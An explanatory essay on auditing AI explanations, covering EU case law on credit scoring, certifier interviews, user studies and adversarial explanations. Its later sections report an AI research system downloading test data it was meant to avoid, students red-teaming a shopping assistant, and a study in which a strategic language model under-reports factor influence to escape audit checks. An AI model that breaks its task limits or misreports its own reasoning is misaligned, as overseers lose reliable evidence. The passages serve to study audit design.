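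The right applies only to fully automated decisions, but the company that calculates a score may not be the one that refuses the contract. The Court had dealt with this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating the score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

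Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The company provided nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment considered the company's duty fulfilled. CK went to court again. The new court noticed that, according to the information she had received, including a score, her credit standing was very good, yet the profile actually used had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month.

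The court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The loan formula shows that an explanation can match the one case a person can see and still be false, which is why the expert wanted the list. The refused applicant has the values 2, 1 and 1 and a score of 8. If the bank claimed that it gave each input a weight of 2, the applicant would calculate 2 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 8 and find nothing wrong, although the real weights are 2, 1 and 3. A second applicant with the same income and neighbourhood but three years of employment would expose the false claim, because the real formula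 gives this person a score of 10 and equal weights would give 12.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This in effect requires fidelity. If the company's result differed from the profile the operator used, the company has to explain how the profile came about.

She must also be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. According to the CJEU's press release, the purpose is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

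The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Under the loan formula, the refused applicant would have reached 10 with an income of 3 or with three years of employment, and 11 with a neighbourhood score of 2. A bank that mentioned only income would be telling the truth but hiding the input most likely to matter in a discrimination case. The duty to make clear which data it used should prevent this, but the applicant might still never learn that one step up in neighbourhood score adds as many points as three years of employment.

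Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, as Austrian law generally did.

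This arrangement suits auditing well because the person gets a short explanation, while an official bound by secrecy can see the formula and the list of other people's scores. However, the Court described the official's task as deciding how much to disclose, and set out no method for testing whether the explanation matches the scoring. An authority that only weighs secrecy against access could pass on a false explanation, so it would do better to recalculate a sample of scores first.

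Article 86 of the AI Act will matter mainly for decisions that the GDPR right doesn't cover, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. A loan officer who reads the trees' score and then refuses the loan may therefore owe the applicant an explanation under the Act, even if the GDPR doesn't require one. That explanation has to cover the main elements of the decision, which may include the officer's own reasons as well as the score, and no analysis of the trees could reveal those reasons.

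### What a satisfactory explanation leaves unproved

An auditor still has to decide whether the bank discriminates by ethnicity, even if its validators' explanations are faithful and stable, its documentation is complete, and every refused applicant gets an accurate, readable letter.

A faithful explanation can provide strong evidence against the bank. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions based on data about ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. If the bank lists ethnicity among the data it used, the auditor has found a likely breach and can confirm it by changing the ethnicity code and checking whether the decision changes. If the list omits ethnicity, the auditor knows only what the bank has disclosed, and CK's case shows why the auditor shouldn't simply trust that disclosure.

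The letters can't show whether outcomes are fair. Among applicants with an income of 2 and one year of employment, the loan formula gives 8 points to those with a neighbourhood score of 1, who are refused, and 11 points to those with a score of 2, who get a loan. If 70% of the ethnic minority applicants in this group live in the lower-scoring neighbourhoods, compared with 20% of the other applicants, the bank approves 30% of the minority applicants and 80% of the others. Every refused applicant receives the same accurate letter. The auditor needs the bank's records of past decisions and an estimate of applicants' ethnicity to find the gap.

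The accuracy figures for each group in an Annex IV file may not reveal the gap either, because the model could predict defaults equally well for both groups and still approve their applications at very different rates. The gap also doesn't settle the legal question, because the bank may be able to justify using the neighbourhood score.

Explanations are no better at ruling out proxies. The FSB describes banks that apply neural networks or gradient boosting (which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors) to data on payment behaviour and cash flow. Each extra input adds combinations that could act as a proxy, and a ranking of single inputs would miss them. The FSB says poor explainability makes it harder to detect bias and confirm compliance with the law. Better explainability makes both easier, but the auditor still has to test how well the inputs predict ethnicity.

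Supervisors may ask the bank to justify its trees by comparing them with a simpler model. A similar and useful test would be to train a version without the neighbourhood score and report how much accuracy it loses and how far the approval gap narrows. If the trees predict defaults almost as well without the score and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, the bank will find it hard to defend using the score, however clearly it explains each refusal.

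## What certifiers and human auditors do with explanations

Makers of machines with safety functions have independent bodies certify that their products meet the relevant standards. Some researchers hope explanations will help certifiers do the same for AI systems. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked people who know both certification and XAI whether this is realistic.

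The researchers interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers found them through their own networks. Thirteen had an expertise in certification of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and five did active research on XAI. The researchers withheld most details of the interviewees' jobs to protect their anonymity, so it isn't clear how many certify products for a living.

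### Two views of explanations in certification

All the experts interviewed considered explainability important, but they said most development teams still don't use it routinely, partly because clients see too little value in it to pay for it. Teams that do use it often pick whatever method is easy to implement. SHAP is popular for this reason, although the experts knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

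They disagreed about how much explanations would matter in certification itself. Some expected explanations to be nearly irrelevant. They pointed out that certifiers can use other measures, such as performance thresholds, and doubted that any method could explain a complex system completely while staying simple enough to be useful. Others, especially those who had used XAI successfully, wanted certifiers to treat an explanation as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a certain property. They argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects and that XAI has helped developers find some.

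Both views can be right, because developers and certifiers need different things. A developer who follows ten leads from SHAP and finds two real faults has gained something, since the eight false leads wasted only time. A certifier has to vouch for the product, and finding two faults doesn't rule out a third.

Nearly all the interviewees thought that explainability can't truly be measured, or can be measured only through studies with users. Yet they repeatedly called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics. Such requirements are easier to set for a system's behaviour than for its explainability. For example, a requirement could limit how often a change of hospital alters a diagnosis, which a certifier can count.

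### Honest evidence that is wrong

Two interviewees raised a more basic problem. Certifiers check whether the manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but they have no process for checking whether it is correct. They assume that a test report describes the actual product.

A dishonest manufacturer can falsify a test report, and Fresz and colleagues note that it can also produce almost any explanation it likes. With XAI, even an honest manufacturer can submit false evidence. In the credit-scoring example, LIME attributed no effect to neighbourhood in the refused applicant's score, although a neighbourhood one step higher would have added 3 points. A certifier who only checked that the file contained an explanation for each decision would have accepted this explanation.

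Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which the researchers think is hardly possible with current methods. Or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced the explanations, but they would need to know a lot about XAI. Testing a sample of the explanations on the system itself, as a bank's internal auditor can, would take less effort. It requires little knowledge of XAI, but it does require access to the running system, which a certifier who works only from documents doesn't have.

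Another interviewee pointed out that software testing relies on two assumptions that fail for machine learning. Testers try one input from a group of similar inputs and assume that the software will handle the rest the same way. They also assume that a competent programmer wrote the software and wouldn't make completely unpredictable errors. But nobody programmed the decisions of a neural network, and it is hard to know which inputs it treats as similar. An explanation with known coverage, such as a reliable anchor, could help by showing the certifier how widely a test result applies.

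Standards bodies may not solve these problems soon. Two interviewees thought explainability is more a question for society than for technical committees, and one added that committee members may not have time to keep up with XAI. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, already recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data, and developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion. But someone has to decide what counts as a pass, and the certifier has to know whether the analysis is right.

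### The call for rules for each sector

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) contacted 50 people for *From Regulation to Interaction* and, between December 2024 and March 2025, interviewed eight European experts about explainability under the EU AI Act. The eight included a legal researcher, consultants on regulatory technology and AI governance, a data engineer and two research scientists. None is listed as an auditor, and all but one worked in the private sector, so the interviews mostly reflect the views of people who have to comply with the Act or advise others on it.

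They complained that the Act doesn't specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several feared that companies would respond with superficial explanations that satisfy the Act's wording but help nobody. They also thought that organisations underestimate how much technical skill XAI tools require. As a remedy, some called for domain-specific rules. One wanted explainability regulated "with sensitivity to specific industry needs", and another expected that rules tailored to each sector would make compliance more practical.

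This supports the case for domain-specific explanations, but only as informed opinion, because nobody in the study had compared an audit under sector rules with one under general rules. Sector rules also don't prevent box-ticking by themselves. If a rule required lenders to name the three main factors in each refusal, a lender could comply by listing SHAP percentages and still leave the auditor unable to tell whether neighbourhood stands in for ethnicity. A rule needs to state something an auditor can test, and people who know the sector are more likely to know what that should be.

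### Data scientists who trusted what they saw

The interviewees who valued XAI said it helps people find faults. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments, though mostly with people who build or use models rather than working auditors.

One of the best-known studies is *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built six such issues into an exercise with US census data from 1994. In one case, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average age. A model trained on these data predicted unusually high incomes at age 38.

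Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model, five using SHAP and six using a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can plot and inspect every part of it. The researchers asked about the affected inputs directly and counted an issue as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

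Even so, participants found only 2.5 of the six issues on average. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today, but only four noticed the problem with age, and one that the data used three different names for working for the federal government. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

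Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and considered the model just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated its readiness highly. People who used GAMs read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, which is another reason to prefer a simple model where one will do.

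This is strong evidence of over-trust, because anyone who had compared the rearranged explanations with common sense or the data should have objected. It is weaker evidence that explanations do harm. Every participant had a tool, so nobody knows how many issues they would have found without one. Data scientists are also used to getting models ready for deployment, while an auditor's job is to look for reasons to object.

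A newer study from Kaur's research group suggests that experience changes the mistake people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, with an average age of 25, as they used SHAP to explore a model of who survived the Titanic. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model. The experts doubted it, wrote their own code to check it and often ignored the charts. The task differed from the one in 2020, so the study doesn't replicate the earlier result.

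SHAP exposed patterns that looked like faults in the data or the model, but several experts were so cautious that they took these patterns as signs that SHAP was unreliable. Only two correctly attributed them to the data or the model. An auditor who made the same mistake as the others would dismiss a true finding. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the model's outputs correctly and the experts 74%, although with 23 people this difference could easily be due to chance.

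So training auditors to distrust explanations isn't enough. They also need to follow up an odd chart with a test of the model.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

The questions in the 2020 study pointed the data scientists to the right inputs, but an auditor often has no such hint. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a fault that the user doesn't already suspect.

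A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has no real connection with what the model should predict. The researchers created such patterns on purpose and tested which models relied on them, so they knew the models' faults for certain. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. To see whether the model relied on the tag, they took untagged X-rays that it had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and measured how many moved into the youngest group. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every pattern they tested.

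Heatmaps highlighted the tag for both faulty and normal models. In a version of the test with photographs of dogs, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the simplest method, the faulty model's heatmaps scored 0.71 and the normal model's scored 0.76. An auditor who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have wrongly concluded that the normal model was faulty too. Other faults didn't show up reliably. When the pattern was a slight blur in the background, no kind of heatmap indicated it reliably.

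The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious patterns. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
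|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. The scores came from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

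The explanations had some use for people without a warning, whose median rating of the faulty model fell from 4 to 3. But a 3 only means they were undecided, which isn't an audit finding. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model by the same amount, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell the two models apart.

This experiment gives some support to domain-specific explanations. Radiologists know that classifiers sometimes rely on hospital markers, so an audit in their field can begin with a list of known failures and test for each. But once the auditor suspects the tag, it is simpler to add the tag to a few hundred X-rays and count how often the model's answer changes. This test needs no explanation method, and Adebayo and colleagues used it to establish which models were faulty.

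Explanations would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody already suspects, but these methods did worst at that. The dermatologists who compared counterfactual images reported cues that nobody had asked about, such as a pink tint, but no one knows how many others they missed. Researchers could test that approach well by planting several faults in a skin-cancer classifier and counting how many the dermatologists find.

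### Fraud analysts at their own work

Many user studies of XAI recruit people online and give them an artificial task, such as guessing what a model will predict. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) instead worked with three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online shop. The shop's model scores each purchase for fraud risk, and analysts review those with scores in the uncertain middle range. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

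The researchers compared seven conditions, with 500 purchases in each. In five of these, the analysts saw an explanation listing six inputs. Three of the five used established explanation methods. The other two used placebos, one listing inputs chosen at random and the other listing details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

The researchers measured decision quality by the share of possible revenue the shop lost to errors. They valued each legitimate purchase at four times its price, to include the customer's future purchases. If an analyst declined a $100 legitimate purchase, they counted a loss of $80, because the customer might pay another way and would probably return. If the analyst approved a $100 fraudulent purchase, they counted a loss of $300, to include penalties and the further fraud it might attract.

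| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per purchase | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 49% |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 41% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 39% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 39% |
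| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 30% |

The score made the analysts much faster, mostly because they referred fewer purchases to a senior colleague, and the times include ten minutes for each referral. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not improve their decisions. The study doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse either, because the differences in revenue lost and fraud caught between the score alone and the real explanations weren't statistically significant. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

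The real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition with the highest losses. They could also tell that something was wrong with the placebos, and reported less confidence when they saw them, but this didn't change how well they decided. Asking users whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor way to judge it.

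Jesus and colleagues had earlier studied the same three analysts at the same shop, and explanations appeared to restore much of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they saw only the score. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and the researchers counted all errors as equally bad. When Amarasinghe and colleagues changed these and several other features to match the analysts' normal work, the benefit disappeared.

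Three analysts is a very small sample, and they saw the conditions in stages, with the explanations last, so practice may have affected the results. The analysts were also judging individual purchases, not auditing the model. Learning that the model relies on an odd input helps an analyst only if it changes the decision about a purchase, but the same information could be important to an auditor.

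The experiment is more directly relevant to human oversight, where a bank or a shop gives its staff explanations to help them catch the model's errors. An auditor could use the same design to test whether this works, by giving some staff random explanations without telling them. If that group catches as many errors as colleagues who get real explanations, the real explanations aren't helping staff catch errors.

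In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with their organisation's past decisions. The researchers also conclude that explanation methods should be designed for particular uses. That is plausible, but they tested only generic methods, so the failure they found doesn't show that tailored ones would succeed.

### Help that doesn't explain the model

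Some newer tools help auditors think of tests, compare results and write up what they find. These tools aren't designed to explain how the audited system works, so any improvement they bring to an audit shouldn't be credited to XAI.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for ordinary users who look for bias and other harms in AI image generators. Users can compare the images from two prompts side by side, see examples of other people's findings, discuss them and write structured reports. Comparison helps because it encourages users to change one thing at a time. In a preliminary study, for instance, one user asked for an African man and his car, then placed the man in the United States and then in Africa to see whether the car would change.

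In the main study, 45 users spent three weeks auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion. Deng and colleagues report that the system helped these users notice and reflect on harms they might otherwise have overlooked. Ten industry practitioners working on generative AI then reviewed the results, found them insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. The 45 auditors were amateurs, and a later paper by some of the same researchers cites the study as an example of auditing with students.

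That later paper, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* by Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), had 71 people audit an AI shopping assistant. These participants, whom the researchers call auditors, were students in a single university course, and most had never tried to make an AI system fail before. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with three AI aids. One aid suggested messages that might make the assistant fail, another pointed out possible failures in the conversation, and the third drafted a report. About half worked without the aids first, and the rest started with them.

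With the aids, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts, and they tried a wider range of approaches. But 35 of the 71 students never succeeded, with or without the aids.

None of the aids explained how the shopping assistant produced its answers, so this result isn't evidence for XAI. The students also received all three aids together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The suggested messages are the most likely cause, because the other two aids were used only after a conversation had ended. Students who had the aids also did better with messages they wrote themselves, succeeding 13% of the time compared with 4% without aids. They may have learned from the suggestions, as some said, but others felt the suggestions had limited their thinking.

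Over-trust was also a problem with the other aids. The aid that looked for failures reported one in 275 of 310 attempts, but the researchers counted only 51 attempts as successful, so at least 224 of its warnings concerned attempts that didn't count as successes. Some may have pointed to other or lesser problems, but several students complained that its warnings were exaggerated. Yet the students recorded the same type of failure as the aid in 96% of the cases it flagged. They also submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports written with AI.

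This may be worse for an audit than an analyst's misplaced confidence in SHAP. An audit report is supposed to record a person's independent judgement, and readers of these reports would have had no way to tell how little the person had contributed. A simple safeguard would be to have auditors record their own verdict before they see the aid's.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail, whose work is closer to real auditing than the students' work. Before acting on a finding, the practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the finding came about and whether they could repeat the attack after a fix. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing aids themselves. Certifiers would have to demand much the same of explanations if they stopped assuming that evidence is correct.

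### An audit agent that points to its evidence

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, report an experiment in which AI help did lead people to faults the researchers already knew about. Their system does scientific research largely by itself and saves a record, called a checkpoint, of every step. A separate audit agent can search these records, explain why the system ran an analysis, trace a claim to the code behind it and rerun the analysis.

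The researchers generated a paper from one of the system's projects and planted errors in it that misrepresented the results. Eight reviewers then had up to an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
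| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large even for such small groups. The four reviewers without the agent found one planted error in total. The reviewers with the agent also reported 19 findings that matched no planted error, which could be real faults in the research or false alarms.

The comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because the same four reviewers also had the checkpoints. A third group with the checkpoints but no agent would show how much the agent added. A test without human reviewers suggests that the records help a lot. The researchers falsified half of 50 claims and asked an audit agent to find the false ones. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its accusations that were right with the share of false claims it caught, and equals 1 if the agent makes no mistakes. The agent scored 0.965 with the records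 and 0.268 with only the report. But people can't read such records in an hour, so reviewers may need both the records and an agent.

The agent's explanations also differ from a heatmap or a SHAP chart because they describe what the research system did, and a reviewer can check them against the code and the saved results. In one session, the agent claimed to have found a numerical error. When the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper, the agent said it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim. In another case, an audit agent traced suspicious predictions to the research system's download of the test data it was supposed to avoid. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and reran the rest of the project.

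## Explanations supplied by the company under audit

A bank that has to explain its own loan model has an incentive not to give the auditor grounds for a complaint. Certifiers tend to assume that a company's evidence is correct, and explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs only if they are truthful. When the company under audit also writes the explanation, it isn't safe to assume that the evidence is correct or that the explanation is truthful.

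*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation adversarial when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have opposing interests. If a bank refuses an applicant, the applicant may want to prove discrimination, so the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest. In a cooperative situation, such as a company developing a skin-cancer system with the doctors who will use it, everyone benefits from a good explanation.

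The bank can get a favorable explanation without lying. Bordt and colleagues list four things the bank controls: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data, such as the comparison group in the loan example. To show how much the method matters, they explained one model's prediction for one person in four ways. SHAP gave the first of the 12 inputs a large contribution, while the counterfactual method DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. An auditor can't simply object that the bank picked the wrong method, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide a complex model's decision among its inputs.

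*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers have produced explanations that hide a model's reliance on forbidden inputs.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the decision can't serve their legal purpose in adversarial situations. This is too sweeping for audits. Explanations that clear the company are a problem, but one that incriminates it is still a strong lead.

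### Checking an explanation against other people's decisions

Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that it refuses nearly everyone with a similar income, employment history and neighbourhood. One applicant can't test this claim, but a consumer group could collect many applicants' decisions and explanations and look for similar people who got a loan. Bhattacharjee and co-author Ulrike von Luxburg worked out how many applicants such a group would need.

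They treat a local explanation as a region of similar cases plus a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions within that region. Anchors fit this description directly, and LIME fits it roughly. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't submit new cases. The aim is to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, which takes three definitions:

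- The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region for which the rule and the model disagree.
- The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the share of the population inside the smallest region that any of the explanations uses.

If γ is 0.1, an explainability loss of 0.2 means that a fifth of applicants received an explanation that is wrong for at least 10% of the people it covers. A simple average of the local losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

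Only people inside the region an explanation covers can contradict it. If the explanation is wrong for 10% of them, the chance that m of them all fit it is 0.9ᵐ, so the auditor must check at least 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Suppose the region includes half of all applicants on each of d independent inputs. It then contains 1/2ᵈ of all applicants, so the auditor needs 29 × 2ᵈ applicants to expect 29 inside it.

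| Inputs | Share of applicants in the region | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 232 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 30,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 30 million |

The auditor can reuse the same sample for every explanation, but each extra input doubles its size.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that cleverer statistics can't remove this problem in general. Let ε be the larger of two errors the auditor tolerates, one in the threshold γ and one in the estimated share. For any auditor, there is a model with a set of explanations for which the estimate misses by more than this at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

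c / (ε × λ^(1 − c′ε)),

where c and c′ are constants. When ε is small, this limit grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditor might hope to combine one or two people from each of thousands of regions. But the proof uses models for which a handful of people from a region, fewer than some number of the order of 1/ε, reveal nothing about whether the explanations are good. The researchers also describe an auditor who succeeds with a sample proportional to 1/λ, so the limit is close to the best possible.

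The proof concerns the worst case, and its constants are too loose for a consumer group to work out how many people to recruit, but it does show that the number depends on the size of the regions. In another of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that is one case in 19,683, and the auditor would need about 570,000 cases to expect 29 in the region.

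A provider can give explanations that cover larger regions, as the Anchors method tries to do. This makes the three-input loan formula easy to check and is realistic for other tables with few inputs, but it is hopeless for a photograph with thousands of pixels. The auditor can also get more access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not specify what kind, but permission to submit invented applications would help a great deal, because the auditor could place all 29 inside the region. The two researchers also conclude that groups of users can never guarantee trust in a model by themselves, though their own results are more encouraging for models with few inputs and large regions.

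SHAP falls outside this framework because a SHAP value comes with neither a region nor a rule. An auditor therefore can't use other people's decisions to contradict a SHAP explanation. If neighbourhood contributed −3 for one applicant, for example, nothing definite follows about the next applicant's decision.

### Choosing the convenient counterfactual

Even if an explanation agrees with every decision a model makes, the company may have chosen it because it suits the company best. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, whose model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few inputs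 as possible, so he should have given her the one about her gender.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked of all the explanations that the provider's models and methods produce for the case. They assume that the provider chose a sound procedure and ranking without regard to the results. In their second example, which shows why this assumption matters, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five changed versions of her application would succeed.

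| Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

The last column is the straight-line distance after rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1. If the lender ranks by the number of inputs changed, the version with an income of €28,000 ranks first, and it suggests that gender matters. If the lender ranks by distance, the version with €26,000 narrowly ranks first, and it leaves gender unchanged. Both rankings are standard, so a lender can look at all five versions, choose one, and then announce the ranking that puts it first.

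Whether an auditor notices that a company is choosing which explanations to show depends on what access the auditor has. Hinns and colleagues tested this on census data, using a version of DiCE that searches for counterfactuals at random. Their imaginary lender avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with full access to the stated procedure, including the code and random seeds, can rerun it. Ten cases were enough to expose the selection when the lender claimed to rank by distance. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the first ten cases did not reveal the selection, because many explanations tied. Eight of the first 100 cases exposed it. At that rate, an auditor checking ten random cases would miss the selection about 43% of the time.

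An auditor with only partial access, for instance without the seeds, has to tell selection from chance. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 cases. One run in each pair could change any input, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer inputs on average, so it looked better on a standard measure of quality.

Hinns and colleagues prove that detection is impossible for an auditor who sees only the explanations, unless something limits the models and methods the provider might have used. With a stated limit, an auditor can catch a careless provider. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model but tells a refused man that he would have got the loan with a lower income, and a refused woman that she would have got it with a higher one. At least one of the lender's statements is false, because in a linear model a higher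 income can't raise one applicant's score and lower another's.

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, and the auditor still doesn't know what the company tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to agree on the ranking, the permitted changes and the reporting rules for each field, such as banking. This is a good argument for domain-specific rules, because every choice the rules settle leaves the company one fewer to exploit.

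Such rules need to be written carefully, however, because if they let lenders exclude changes to gender, Alice's explanation isn't cherry-picked but still tells her just as little about its role. An auditor with query access can avoid this problem by resubmitting Alice's application as a man's. That one query is enough to find the fault, whereas proving that Bob concealed it may take a hundred explanations.

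### Checking what the report leaves out

Even with query access, an auditor with limited resources has to choose which inputs to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that starting with the inputs the company's explanation ranks highest rewards the company for leaving things out of that explanation.

They study language models that answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced the answer. The auditor checks a factor by replacing it n times and calculating D, the share of replacements that change the answer. The true influence, Δ, is the probability that a replacement changes it. If the model reported p, its penalty is (p − D)², which averages

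(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The first term is zero for an honest report. The second is noise from using only a few replacements, so even an honest report is penalized whenever the auditor checks the factor. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, reporting zero importance for a factor avoids the noise penalty.

Suppose a language model gives advice on a loan, and replacing either the income or the neighbourhood changes the advice half the time. The auditor can check only one factor, using three replacements. An honest model receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083, but a model that reports zero for both factors receives no penalty because the auditor never checks it.

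The auditor can remove this incentive by reserving some checks that don't depend on the report. The table gives the average penalties in the loan example if the auditor splits these checks evenly between the two factors.

| Share of checks reserved | Replacements per check | Penalty for an honest report | Penalty for reporting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
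| 25% | 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 3 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

Zhang and colleagues found that reserving 10% was nearly always enough. Here, 10% is not enough with three replacements, because a factor that changes the answer half the time produces the most noise. It is just enough with ten replacements.

The researchers first used influences measured in 4,000 cases to calculate which reports would best serve a perfectly strategic agent. When the checks depended on the report, the agent reported zero influence for 36.9% of factors, although these did have influence. Adding a bonus for reporting factors led it to exaggerate irrelevant ones instead. All of its ratings were truthful when no check depended on the report, and about 98% were when the auditor kept 10% of the checks independent of it.

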